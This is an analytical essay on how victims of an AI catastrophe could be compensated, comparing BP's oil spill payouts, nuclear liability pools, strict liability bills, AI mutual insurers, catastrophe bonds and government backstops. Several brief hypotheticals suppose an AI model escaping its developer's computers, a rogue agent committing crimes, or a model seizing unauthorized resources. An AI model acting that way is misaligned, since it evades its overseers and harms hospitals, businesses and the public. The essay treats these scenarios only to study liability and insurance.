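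A county that cleans its own beach first bills the responsible party. If the company denies the claim or hasn't settled it within 90 days, the county can sue or claim the money from the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)*. A fisherman who has lost a season's income follows much the same process. The fund gets most of its money from a levy on each barrel of oil, which was 8 cents in 2010. The Coast Guard can also use the fund to start a cleanup before anyone has settled who will pay.

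In 2010 the fund held roughly $1.6 billion and could spend at most $1 billion on one spill. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Liability Limits Report 2013* (2013) explains that no more than $500 million of that could go toward natural resource damage. Congress set the limit so that a single spill couldn't empty the fund.

Both limits are higher now. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2014) raised the damages cap to $133.65 million to adjust for inflation since 1990, and the cap is now about $167.8 million (Federal Register, 2023). The fund can now spend $1.5 billion on one spill (Congressional Research Service, *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax*). Its balance was expected to reach $9.7 billion by the end of fiscal 2024, more than six times that limit (Congressional Research Service, *Oil Spills*).

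While the well was still leaking, some senators tried to raise the damages cap to $10 billion. Others blocked the increase, partly because they thought small drilling companies could never insure against that much. AI startups could make the same argument.

### What BP paid

BP said within weeks that it would pay all legitimate claims and ignore the liability cap. On June 16, after its executives met President Obama at the White House, it agreed to put $20 billion into an escrow account, which would hold the money until victims' claims were decided. BP had only about $8 billion in cash at the end of 2009. It promised to pay $5 billion during 2010 and $1.25 billion a quarter after that. It also pledged American assets as security, suspended its dividend and began selling oil fields.

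Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who had run the government's September 11 victim compensation fund, took charge of the claims. His Gulf Coast Claims Facility opened in August 2010 and paid about $6.2 billion to more than 220,000 people and businesses in a year and a half. If BP had successfully relied on the cap, BP's damages payments and the trust fund would together have provided at most $1.075 billion under the Act, about a sixth of what the facility paid. Under today's limits, the maximum would be about $1.67 billion, a little over a quarter of what it paid.

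Many claimants thought the facility was slow and too close to BP. BP paid Feinberg's firm $850,000 a month at first, and in February 2011 federal judge Carl Barbier ordered BP to stop describing Feinberg as fully independent. The facility also offered quick final payments of $5,000 to individuals and $25,000 to businesses if they gave up their right to sue. Someone short of money might accept before knowing how long the fishing would stay bad. Auditors later found that the facility had wrongly rejected or underpaid about 7,300 claimants, who received another $64 million.

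In 2012 a court-supervised settlement replaced most of Feinberg's work. BP expected it to cost $7.8 billion but agreed to pay without an overall limit. The settlement used a presumption of causation, as the black lung program does. Businesses nearest the coast didn't have to prove that the spill had caused their losses, while many farther inland had to show that their revenue fell after the spill and later recovered. BP complained that it was paying firms whose losses had nothing to do with the spill. The courts held BP to the agreement, and the cost passed $10 billion.

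Cleanup workers who blamed the oil for lasting illness did much worse. Most of those who accepted BP's medical settlement got $1,300 or less, and judges dismissed nearly all of the thousands of later lawsuits, usually because the workers couldn't prove what had made them ill.

The largest single agreement came in April 2016, when Judge Barbier approved a settlement between BP, the federal government and the Gulf states:

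| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Restoring natural resources | 8.1 |
| Further environmental damage, if found later | up to 0.7 |
| Clean Water Act penalty | 5.5 |
| Economic losses of five states | 4.9 |
| Economic losses of local governments | up to 1.0 |
| Other federal claims | 0.6 |
| Total | up to 20.8 |

BP can spread most of these payments over about 16 years. By early 2018 it put the total cost of the accident at about $65 billion, and the figure has risen a little since. BP could deduct much of this cost from its taxable income. In July 2016 it reported a cost of $61.6 billion before tax and $44 billion after tax, so taxpayers were in effect covering more than a quarter.

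### Why the money was there

Cameras on the seabed filmed the oil coming out of a well that BP had leased, so its source was clear. Most of the damage could also be measured in money. A shrimper could compare his 2010 income with his 2009 tax return, and a hotel could count its empty rooms. Officials valued the damage to nature mainly by the cost of restoring marshes and other habitats. BP's wealth did little to help claimants who had to prove what caused their individual harm, as the sick cleanup workers did.

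BP gave up less than it seemed to when it waived the cap. A finding of gross negligence would have removed the cap anyway, and Judge Barbier made that finding in September 2014. The finding also raised the maximum Clean Water Act penalty from $1,100 to $4,300 a barrel. He found that 3.19 million barrels had entered the Gulf, so the maximum total penalty rose from $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion. BP also had good reasons to cooperate, because it wanted to keep drilling in American waters and prosecutors were investigating it.

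BP could pay for the spill mainly because it was very rich, with a profit of about $16.6 billion in 2009. Insurance contributed little. BP mostly insured itself, and when it tried to claim on the rig owner's $750 million of coverage, the Texas Supreme Court ruled against it. BP paid over many years from oil income and asset sales.

BP's share price fell by more than half in about two months, wiping out roughly $100 billion of its market value. This loss hurt shareholders more than the spill's victims, because the accident did little damage to the assets BP would use to pay for it. Oil from its fields in Azerbaijan or the North Sea sold for the same price as before, and other oil companies were willing to buy those fields.

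### What frontier developers have

Anthropic has more cash than BP had in 2010. It filed to go public in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised. The cash on hand is twice what Deepwater Horizon has cost BP. Trout's finding that Anthropic might have needed investors' help to pay $20 billion was based on mid-2025 figures and is now out of date.

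Anthropic's profits are a weaker source of payment. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, or about $1.8 billion in adjusted operating profit. At that rate, paying $65 billion would take almost nine years of operating profit. Anthropic has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, about six times its cash, though some of that may be easy to cancel. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) reports that an agreement to rent capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month lets either side leave with 90 days' notice.

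Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon look more like BP, because they have large profits from other businesses. The many smaller developers have neither Anthropic's cash nor Alphabet's profits.

Liability insurance adds little to AI companies' ability to pay. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI couldn't buy as much coverage for new AI risks as its lawsuits might require. The newspaper put OpenAI's coverage at up to $300 million, and one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only 1.5 percent of BP's escrow account. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would pay part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

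The policies that developers hold probably wouldn't cover a catastrophe. Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, so a foreign government's attack on a power grid could fall under both exclusions. They also limit the payment for any single error, however many people sue over it. All US property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in surplus, the capital that backs their coverage of every house, car and factory they insure. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns investors that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" couldn't cover a catastrophic AI incident.

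So the responsible company might well pay for some AI catastrophes, as BP did after Deepwater Horizon. If one of Anthropic's models escaped from the company's computers and did $20 billion in damage to hospitals and businesses, investigators could probably identify the source, accountants could price most of the losses, and Anthropic could pay from cash. If the damage were $1 trillion, its cash would cover 13 percent. If criminals used a small developer's open model, even $1 billion in damage might exceed the developer's assets, and investigators might not be able to identify the model.

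The government would have less to bargain with than it had in 2010. No federal cap limits what a frontier developer owes, so a developer couldn't offer to waive one. The threat of unlimited damages would also have little effect on a company that has no assets left.

### A reserve that falls with the event

Anthropic's valuation is much larger than its cash. INDmoney's *Anthropic IPO Watch* gives headline valuations of $965 billion for Anthropic and $852 billion for OpenAI. At that valuation, Anthropic could raise $100 billion for victims by selling about a tenth of the company. But it would have to sell after the catastrophe, when investors would probably pay less.

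Suppose a developer has $100 billion in cash and an AI business that investors value at $800 billion. One of its models then causes $300 billion in damage. New investors would supply no more than the business was still worth to them, so the most the developer could pay is its cash plus the remaining value of the business. Leaving aside its other creditors:

| Fall in the value of the business | Most the developer could pay | Share of the damage |
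|---|---|---|
| None | $900 billion | All |
| 55 percent, about as far as BP's shares fell | $460 billion | All |
| 90 percent | $180 billion | 60 percent |
| 100 percent | $100 billion | 33 percent |

BP could sell an oil field in one country to pay for a spill in another. A developer that sells only AI gets nearly all its income from a few closely related models. If one of them causes a catastrophe, customers may abandon the rest and regulators may suspend them. Its researchers can leave for a rival within weeks. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects an AI agent's failure to affect investors through both legal liability and tighter regulation, so the company would owe damages while its income was falling. A 90 percent fall is therefore more plausible for such a company than it was for BP.

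The fall would be smaller if investors blamed the developer's carelessness instead of the technology. The developer's customers might then want the same models under new management, and a rival might pay a good price for those models.

AI share prices can also fall together without any catastrophe. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent, leaving it about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters attributed the November 5 drop to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. A catastrophe that made people doubt the whole technology would give investors a much stronger reason to sell.

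Later that month the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque," as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion in bonds during 2026. Financing is circular when a supplier helps finance a customer's purchases by investing in the customer or guaranteeing its debts. For instance, capefearadvisors describes a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion in debt, of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

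If Anthropic stopped paying for those chips, Broadcom might have to pay instead, and Google and Amazon could lose a large customer. A government that expected the rest of the AI industry to cover one developer's damage would find some of those companies short of money because of the same event.

Suppliers also compete with victims for whatever is left. In a bankruptcy, lenders with security over particular assets are paid first, and people with damages claims usually share the remainder with suppliers and other unsecured creditors. Suppose a developer with Anthropic's cash and computing commitments causes $100 billion in damage, and its other assets turn out to be worthless. If suppliers could claim the full $800 billion in commitments, victims would receive $14.6 billion. In practice, suppliers can usually claim only what they lose after renting the capacity to someone else, though few companies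 might want to rent it after an AI catastrophe. If suppliers' losses came to $200 billion, victims would receive about $44 billion.

### The liability argument of 2026

The Trump administration has relied on lawsuits to make AI developers careful. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that "the best way to guarantee safety" was to hold developers liable for what they build. He urged Congress not to give them "a blank check on liability" (Bracken 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

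When Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a plan to slow AI development, Bessent accused the labs of wanting an exemption in return. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations" while companies work out voluntary standards. This sounds more like permission for competitors to talk to each other than immunity from victims' claims. The accusation fits OpenAI better, since OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI.

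Bessent returned to the subject on CNBC a week later. Pringle reports that he said the Hugging Face break-in was the responsibility of OpenAI's management and that the labs "can slow down any time they want to." Bessent has a point about incentives, since developers would have less reason to be careful if the government promised to pay their damages. But refusing to shield developers from liability doesn't give them more money to pay damages, and Shavell's model suggests that liability can replace regulation only for harm that the developer can afford to pay for.

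It is also unclear whether existing law would make anyone pay. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Weil worries that an agent might commit what would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

Members of Congress have drafted two remedies. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable only if they failed to reasonably restrict their models' hacking capabilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

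In November the administration's Super Intelligence Force recommended that agencies limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months, though a month earlier it had threatened developers that were slow to report incidents. In *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026), an official says the old standards may discourage companies from sharing information. The recommendation is about what agencies do, so it doesn't obviously affect a hospital's right to sue. More reports might help the hospital learn which model was involved.

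### Strict liability and an empty account

The Future of Life Institute's model state bill, published in July 2026, would make a developer strictly liable when its frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths, injuries and damage can be added up over 12 months. The developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own.

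The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when only the developer has the evidence about design and training. This is a good argument for strict liability against a solvent developer. A hospital with $50 million in losses could avoid years of dispute over whether the safety testing was adequate.

If the developer is insolvent, a rule that makes more claims succeed doesn't add any money. Suppose a developer has $100 billion and causes $400 billion in damage, and only victims with half of the losses could prove negligence. Under a negligence rule, those victims would recover 50 cents on the dollar and the others nothing, while under strict liability everyone would recover 25 cents. That may be fairer, and less of the $100 billion would go to lawyers, but the victims would still be about $300 billion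 short.

Strict liability can even be a weaker incentive than negligence when a company can't pay in full, as Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). For example, a developer might have $100 billion in assets and a 1 percent yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. A safeguard that costs $800 million a year would halve the risk and save society $5 billion a year in expected damage.

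Under strict liability, the safeguard reduces the developer's expected loss from $1 billion a year to $500 million. That saving is less than the safeguard's $800 million cost, so the developer doesn't buy it. Under a negligence rule that requires the safeguard, a developer that buys it owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. Spending $800 million then eliminates the full $1 billion expected loss, so the developer buys the safeguard. This works only if courts know which safeguards to require and can tell whether a developer used them, which the institute doubts.

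Victims could recover more money under the bill when several developers contributed to a model. If a startup modified a large company's open model and caused $10 billion in damage, the two would be jointly and severally liable, so victims could collect the whole sum from the large company. The original developer would remain liable for foreseeable harm for five years after it released the model. This would help victims if the original developer is rich and within reach of American courts, but not if the model's only developer has run out of money.

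In other respects, the bill shields wealthy companies from liability. Tsalidis exempts passive investors, lenders and cloud providers that don't manage a model's development, as well as businesses that use the model. A technology giant that owned a tenth of a bankrupt developer and rented the developer most of its chips could lose its investment but would owe victims nothing under the bill. Making investors liable would bring in more money, but it would also make it harder for developers to raise the cash that victims might later need.

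Victims of an insolvent developer could otherwise recover more only if someone else, such as its peers, had agreed to pay, or if the developer had been required to set money aside. The bill doesn't require developers to hold insurance or reserves. The Oil Pollution Act does require offshore operators in federal waters to prove in advance that they can pay at least $35 million, although that is a very low minimum.

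## Industry pools, catastrophe bonds and government backstops for AI

The Price-Anderson Act goes further than the Future of Life Institute's bill by requiring US nuclear reactor owners to buy insurance and help pay for one another's accidents. Congress passed the act in 1957, when power companies were wary of building reactors because a single accident could ruin them. Most proposals to pay for AI catastrophes copy some part of the act.

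### Three layers for a nuclear accident

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each nuclear plant site must carry $500 million in liability insurance, the most that private insurers will sell. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors owe retrospective premiums of up to $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. (The total was about $13 billion in 2020, and some AI proposals still use that figure.) With a 5 percent surcharge, the insurance and premiums together can reach $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would have to decide whether to pay the rest, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

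| Who pays | $5 billion accident | $100 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Owners of all reactors | $4.5 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Congress, if it agrees | Nothing | $83.7 billion |

After the $5 billion accident, owners would pay about $47 million per reactor. The Act lets the government collect at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims might wait two years for the full amount. After the $100 billion accident, owners would need more than six years to pay their maximum, and the two layers together would cover 16 percent of the damage. If three reactors at one site released radiation, as at Fukushima, the limit would rise to $47.8 billion because owners would owe premiums for each of the three.

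No US nuclear accident has cost more than the first layer of insurance covers. The largest payments, about $71 million, followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says that insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return what they didn't spend, and that people sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also replaced lost wages for more than 600 people and families. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The first layer has a good record, but the retrospective premiums, which people making AI proposals most want to copy, have never been used to pay a claim.

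The first layer also shows that insurers can cover a hazard that has no loss history. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) explains that statistical pricing is impossible for nuclear accidents, so underwriters rely on judgment. They treat the whole industry as one risk over several decades and expect future premiums to help pay for past losses. In 2025 a site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for $500 million of coverage, which would be enough to fund one full payout about every 450 years.

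No single insurer would take on the risk of a nuclear accident, so a group of them share it through a pool, American Nuclear Insurers. Several insurers left the pool after the September 11 attacks, and another left after Fukushima. The pool still raised its coverage limits over time, but an AI pool could not count on its members to stay after a catastrophe.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the Price-Anderson Act's liability cap a subsidy because reactor owners don't pay to insure against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that the act gives victims an assured source of money, which an ordinary lawsuit might not.

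In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office, in *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, valued the subsidy at only about $600,000 a year per reactor. It assumed that accidents causing around $500 billion in damage would happen three times in 100 million years. Multiplying those figures gives $15,000 a year, which doesn't match the published estimate. But even a subsidy ten times that estimate, $6 million a year, would be worth only about 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

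The subsidy is small because the agency thought a huge accident was extremely unlikely. If AI developers had the same $16.3 billion cap and a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, the cap would save them $9.8 billion a year in expected damages. A government that copied Price-Anderson's cap for an industry with a higher accident rate could therefore be granting a large subsidy.

### Capped liability with compulsory insurance

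AI proposals differ mainly in who pays first and who pays when that money runs out. To compare them, suppose an AI model causes $60 billion in damage. Its developer can pay $20 billion from its own assets, and four other developers are still solvent.

Trout's 2024 proposal is the closest copy of Price-Anderson. It applies to "Critical AI Occurrences," events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap, and victims couldn't sue anyone else. The developer would have to carry insurance. Its insurers would pay first, and it would owe any uninsured remainder up to the cap. Trout expects government reinsurance or indemnity to cover risks that nobody can insure.

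Even without a liability cap, bankruptcy limits what developers pay. If a cap is well above a developer's assets and the developer has to insure up to it, victims get more than they would under unlimited liability. Trout also argues that even rich developers should have to insure, because the companies that most underestimate the danger will tend to move fastest and win the market. A premium makes them pay now for a risk they would otherwise discount.

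Trout thinks commercial insurers could offer one company roughly $20 billion of insurance, and finding more would be difficult. If the cap were $100 billion, insurers would pay the first $20 billion of the $60 billion loss and the developer would pay the next $20 billion. The government or the victims would bear the remaining $20 billion.

Making the developer the only possible defendant spares victims a dispute over whom to sue, as exclusive liability did in Japan. It also limits insurers' exposure, since they can't face claims from one accident under dozens of policies. This works for reactors because nobody can run one without a federal license and insurance. But anyone can download an open-weight model from a foreign developer that has no American insurance. Victims could then sue only that developer, which is beyond their reach, not the American business that used the model carelessly.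 Congress could avoid this by making liability exclusive only when the developer is insured.

### Making rivals pay

Under Friedman's shared residual liability, the developer that caused the harm pays first, and the other developers pay what it can't. The scheme is modeled on the state guaranty associations that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. In the $60 billion example, the developer would pay its $20 billion and its four rivals would owe the remaining $40 billion. That would be $10 billion each if they split it equally, though Friedman would adjust the shares for risk. If the rivals ran out of money too, victims would bear the rest of the loss.

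The developer doesn't have to be bankrupt before its rivals start paying. Friedman considers starting their payments at a fixed amount, at a percentage of what the developer can afford, or when a public authority decides. A government might prefer to keep a bankrupt developer going if the developer was close to a safety breakthrough, or if a foreign competitor would otherwise buy its technology.

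An earlier trigger gives the developer less reason to be careful. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance each year of causing the $60 billion loss, and a safeguard costing $150 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents $300 million a year in expected damage. How much of that benefit goes to the developer depends on the trigger:

| Rivals start paying after | Developer saves | Each rival saves |
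|---|---|---|
| The developer has paid $20 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| The developer has paid $5 billion | $25 million | $69 million |

The developer would not buy the safeguard on its own in either case. Friedman suggests making the rivals' payments a loan that the developer must repay, and cutting off government grants to developers that trigger the scheme. The public now pays for a reckless developer's accidents, and he sees an advantage in making its rivals pay instead, because they would then have a reason to watch it.

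His argument holds in this example only if the rivals cooperate. With the bankruptcy trigger, no single rival would pay $150 million to save $50 million. But if each of the four contributed $15 million, the developer's cost would fall to $90 million, less than the $100 million it saves. Five companies can make such a deal more easily than 95 could. They would still have to agree on how much the safeguard reduces the risk, and competition law would have to allow them to negotiate.

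Friedman admits that the scheme depends on ordinary liability law. If courts rarely hold the first developer liable, its rivals have nothing to fear.

### A mutual for a handful of developers

Dattani, Trout and Kvist proposed in September 2026 that frontier developers form a mutual insurer to enforce standards, review one another's incidents and pool safety research. They argue that courts are too slow, and that most lawsuits end in settlements written by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

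Suppose the mutual covers the $40 billion that the developer in the example can't pay. A fair premium would be $400 million a year. If the developer buys the safeguard and the mutual's inspectors can tell that the risk has halved, the developer's premium falls by $200 million. The developer also saves $100 million on its own expected loss, so it receives the entire $300 million benefit and has a financial reason to spend $150 million on the safeguard.

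The mutual's finances are less attractive. Five members with the same risk would together pay in $2 billion a year, so the mutual would need 20 years without a catastrophe to save $40 billion. The chance of that is only about 37 percent. Until it had saved that much, the mutual would have to collect from members after an accident, as Price-Anderson does, and each of the four remaining members would owe up to $10 billion.

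The nuclear industry's pool can absorb a few defaults, because two reactors out of 95 supply only about 2 percent of the retrospective premiums. If two of the four surviving AI developers couldn't pay, victims would lose half the premiums. Developers might well default together, since a shared flaw or a market panic could hit the whole industry. They may also refuse to join a pool unless the law requires it, because pooling very fat-tailed losses can make each member worse off.

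The usual examples of successful mutuals had more members than an AI mutual would, or covered a different kind of loss. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) cites the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. But a city has thousands of houses, and most fires burn only a few of them. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues prefer the example of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by power companies. The mutual provides the insurance that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires for stabilizing and decontaminating a damaged plant, but power companies get their insurance for claims by the public from the commercial pool. The nuclear mutual is therefore better evidence that competitors will inspect one another than that they will compensate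 the public.

The mutual's advocates also have a commercial interest in AI insurance. Kvist and Dattani founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies AI systems against its own standard and requires that certification for coverage. Trout is a research fellow there (Trout 2026, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*). AIUC would probably gain customers if governments made insurance compulsory. Trout wrote the 2024 proposal as an independent researcher and says AIUC did not fund the 2025 article on regulation by insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has 37 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim. They include employees of AIUC, the insurers QBE and Generali, and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI.

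### Selling the risk to investors

Developers could also collect the money before a catastrophe from people outside the industry. Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil, writing in AI Frontiers in January 2026, proposed doing this with catastrophe bonds:

1. The developer sets up a separate company, which sells the bonds and keeps investors' money in safe assets.
2. Each year the developer pays the investors interest, much like an insurance premium.
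3. If a specified AI disaster occurs, the separate company releases some or all of the money for victims, and the investors lose it.
4. If no disaster occurs before the bond ends, investors get their money back.

The developer would still owe any damages above the value of the bond. The bond's advantage is that the first payment doesn't depend on the developer's assets, so it would be made even if a catastrophe wiped out the value of every AI company.

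The bonds would be expensive, however. Reti and Weil guess that investors would face an expected loss of 2 percent a year. Investors in unfamiliar risks also want a premium of several times their expected loss, so the developer would pay 10 to 14 percent a year. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million. The expected payout would be $7 million to $10 million a year, so the developers would pay five to seven times that amount.

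That initial market couldn't fully pay for even $1 billion in property damage, the minimum for an event to count as a catastrophe by that measure. It would cover less than 1 percent of the $60 billion loss. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Covering $60 billion at the same prices would cost developers $6 billion to $8.4 billion a year.

Choosing a catastrophe bond's trigger involves a tradeoff between speed and accuracy. If the bond pays only after a court awards damages, victims may wait for years. If it pays after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to more than a set amount of resources, the money could arrive within days. That would help when an outbreak or a runaway model requires early spending, but the event might turn out to be harmless, or a real catastrophe might not fit the definition. A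 bond could also pay once AI-related losses across the industry pass a set total. Nobody would have to identify the developer, but careless developers would benefit along with careful ones. Reti and Weil suggest moving the money into escrow when a technical trigger is met and releasing it after a court confirms liability.

They would reward safety by tying each developer's interest rate to an independent index of its safety practices. They add that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest that AI is riskier than developers or regulators had assumed. It might equally show that investors can't judge the risk. Trout and colleagues point out that developers know far more about their models than investors do, and that someone would have to pay for a costly assessment before the bonds could be sold. They also note that such bonds supply only about 0.5 percent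 of cyber insurance coverage.

Investors have another reason to demand a high price. Hurricanes don't usually coincide with stock market crashes, but a disaster big enough to trigger an AI bond would probably send AI shares down too. Reti and Weil suggest investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks.

### A government promise

A $60 billion loss exceeds what most of these private arrangements could reliably pay, and several trillion dollars is far beyond all of them. CSIS therefore recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop. Private insurance and developers would pay first, an industry pool next and the government last. Congress would wait to set the amounts until an incident database and a survey of gaps in coverage had shown which losses insurers can't handle. (The nonprofit Fathom, which sponsored the CSIS paper, developed the system of independent safety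 verification that the paper also recommends.)

CSIS mentions about $500 million in private coverage and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and attributes these figures to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. But that report gives $500 million and about $13 billion as the layers for nuclear power, and labels the proportions in its AI diagram as illustrative. If private coverage paid $500 million and the industry pool paid $20 billion, the government would pay the remaining $39.5 billion of the $60 billion loss, about two-thirds.

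A developer that expects the government to pay for its largest accidents has less reason to prevent them, even in years when no accident happens. CSIS overlooks this effect when it argues that, if private insurance develops well, a government backstop would never be triggered and "thus would cost nothing." Trout and colleagues note that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit, but this doesn't show that a backstop costs nothing, because any insurer looks profitable if it has never had a large claim.

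A better argument for an explicit government promise to cover losses is that the government would probably compensate victims anyway, so it may as well demand security measures, disclosure and premiums from developers in advance. It could also give insurers summary scores that no private company could produce, drawn from classified tests of whether models help people make weapons.

A backstop might also prevent some of the economic damage that follows a catastrophe. The same report estimates that the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, only $56 billion of it from the loss of life and property. Fear caused much of the rest, and insurers' new terrorism exclusions also grounded airlines and stopped construction projects whose lenders required coverage. In the report's worst case, an AI catastrophe with $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars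 in economic output. No fund could compensate everyone for that, but a backstop that kept insurers selling policies might make the slump smaller.

The federal terrorism insurance program that followed those attacks divides losses differently. As Carpenter and two co-authors explain, each insurer first pays a deductible based on its premiums, and the government pays most of the losses above it. Unless total losses are extremely large, the Treasury must then recover much or all of its money through surcharges on commercial insurance, so businesses that had nothing to do with the attack would repay the government. CSIS prefers Price-Anderson because it makes the industry that creates the hazard pay before the government does.

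Whichever version Congress chose, it would have to define an AI catastrophe precisely. After a cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of roughly $1.4 billion. They settled only in January 2024, a day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. CSIS wants the law to specify the kind of model failure, the minimum loss and the official who certifies the event.

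*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes combining most of these ideas. Commercial insurers and a mutual would take the first losses, and bonds would pass some of the risk to investors. Rivals might cover damages that would otherwise bankrupt the responsible developer, and the government would take the excess. This combination could pay for more than any single design, but several layers depend on the same few companies. In the example, the same four developers are both the mutual's members and the rivals who share residual liability, so their $40 billion can be counted only once.

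### Can insurers make AI safer?

Much of the case for these schemes rests on the hope that insurers will make AI safer as well as pay for accidents. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that insurers have a stronger reason than auditors to be accurate, because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt this because of what happened in cyber insurance. Insurers had little data, since most companies weren't required to report attacks. They assessed customers with questionnaires that missed important technical details, and brokers and clients resisted anything more intrusive. Premiums mostly depended on a customer's revenue or industry, so better security earned little or no discount. The surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers,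 who doubled or tripled many premiums.

Insurers often didn't learn from their own claims. The lawyers they sent to handle an incident sometimes avoided recording which safeguards had been in place, because a plaintiff might use the record in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to behave similarly, helping customers limit their liability without making their systems much safer. Both scholars would rather start with mandatory reporting.

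In a December 2025 article, Trout accepts that insurance can make things worse, because a company with coverage has less to lose from an accident (moral hazard). Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and research outweigh that effect. Trout thinks this is unlikely for ordinary product failures, because customers already punish companies for those. Trout thinks it is more likely for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, where market pressure is weak and overconfidence does the most damage.

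Trout expects success only under particular conditions. A broad requirement to buy some AI insurance would repeat the problems of cyber insurance. Trout instead wants a law that leads to one specialized insurer, preferably a mutual, that covers a few large developers only for catastrophes that normal policies exclude. Developers couldn't satisfy the law by setting up their own insurer, since that would only move their money between accounts.

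This answers part of the objection. Many cyber insurers kept using questionnaires instead of more accurate checks because they feared losing customers to less demanding competitors. Developers required to use a single mutual couldn't switch to a less demanding insurer. With only a few members, the mutual could send engineers into each company for months. Strict liability would also reduce the lawyers' motive to hide evidence, because victims wouldn't need to prove carelessness.

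But a monopoly insurer would know no more than anyone else about which safeguards prevent a catastrophe. Nuclear inspectors can check a pump against a known way for reactors to fail, whereas AI inspectors can check whether a developer ran its tests but have much less evidence about whether passing them makes a catastrophe unlikely. A mutual's members might also agree on lax standards, since strict ones would slow them all down.

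The nuclear industry's self-policing worked partly because a regulator could intervene. Members of the nuclear mutual must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive lost his job. Trout attributes the institute's success partly to the constant threat of government action. An AI mutual would also need a regulator with the power to stop a dangerous model. Trout and the skeptics disagree less about this than it first appears, since Trout says insurance can't fully replace regulation.

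### When competitors make the rules

US antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, and a mutual insurer or shared-liability scheme would need many such agreements. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would survive the "rule of reason," under which courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. To remove doubt, he would include an explicit antitrust exemption in the law that creates the scheme.

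Agreements between developers to share a tool that detects dangerous behavior, or to hire the same auditor, are easier to defend than an agreement to hold back a model until it passes certain tests. Developers who share a tool or an auditor can still compete on price and quality. Holding back a model might prevent a catastrophe, but it also keeps a product off the market, and customers could reasonably suspect that rivals were protecting their profits.

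Compulsory coverage could also let the largest developers keep out startups. If they own the only insurer, they could refuse to cover a startup or charge it too much. Trout suggests regulating premiums. Congress could also require the mutual to accept any developer that meets published standards and let a public agency hear appeals. The exemption could then cover safety rules but not agreements on the prices developers charge.

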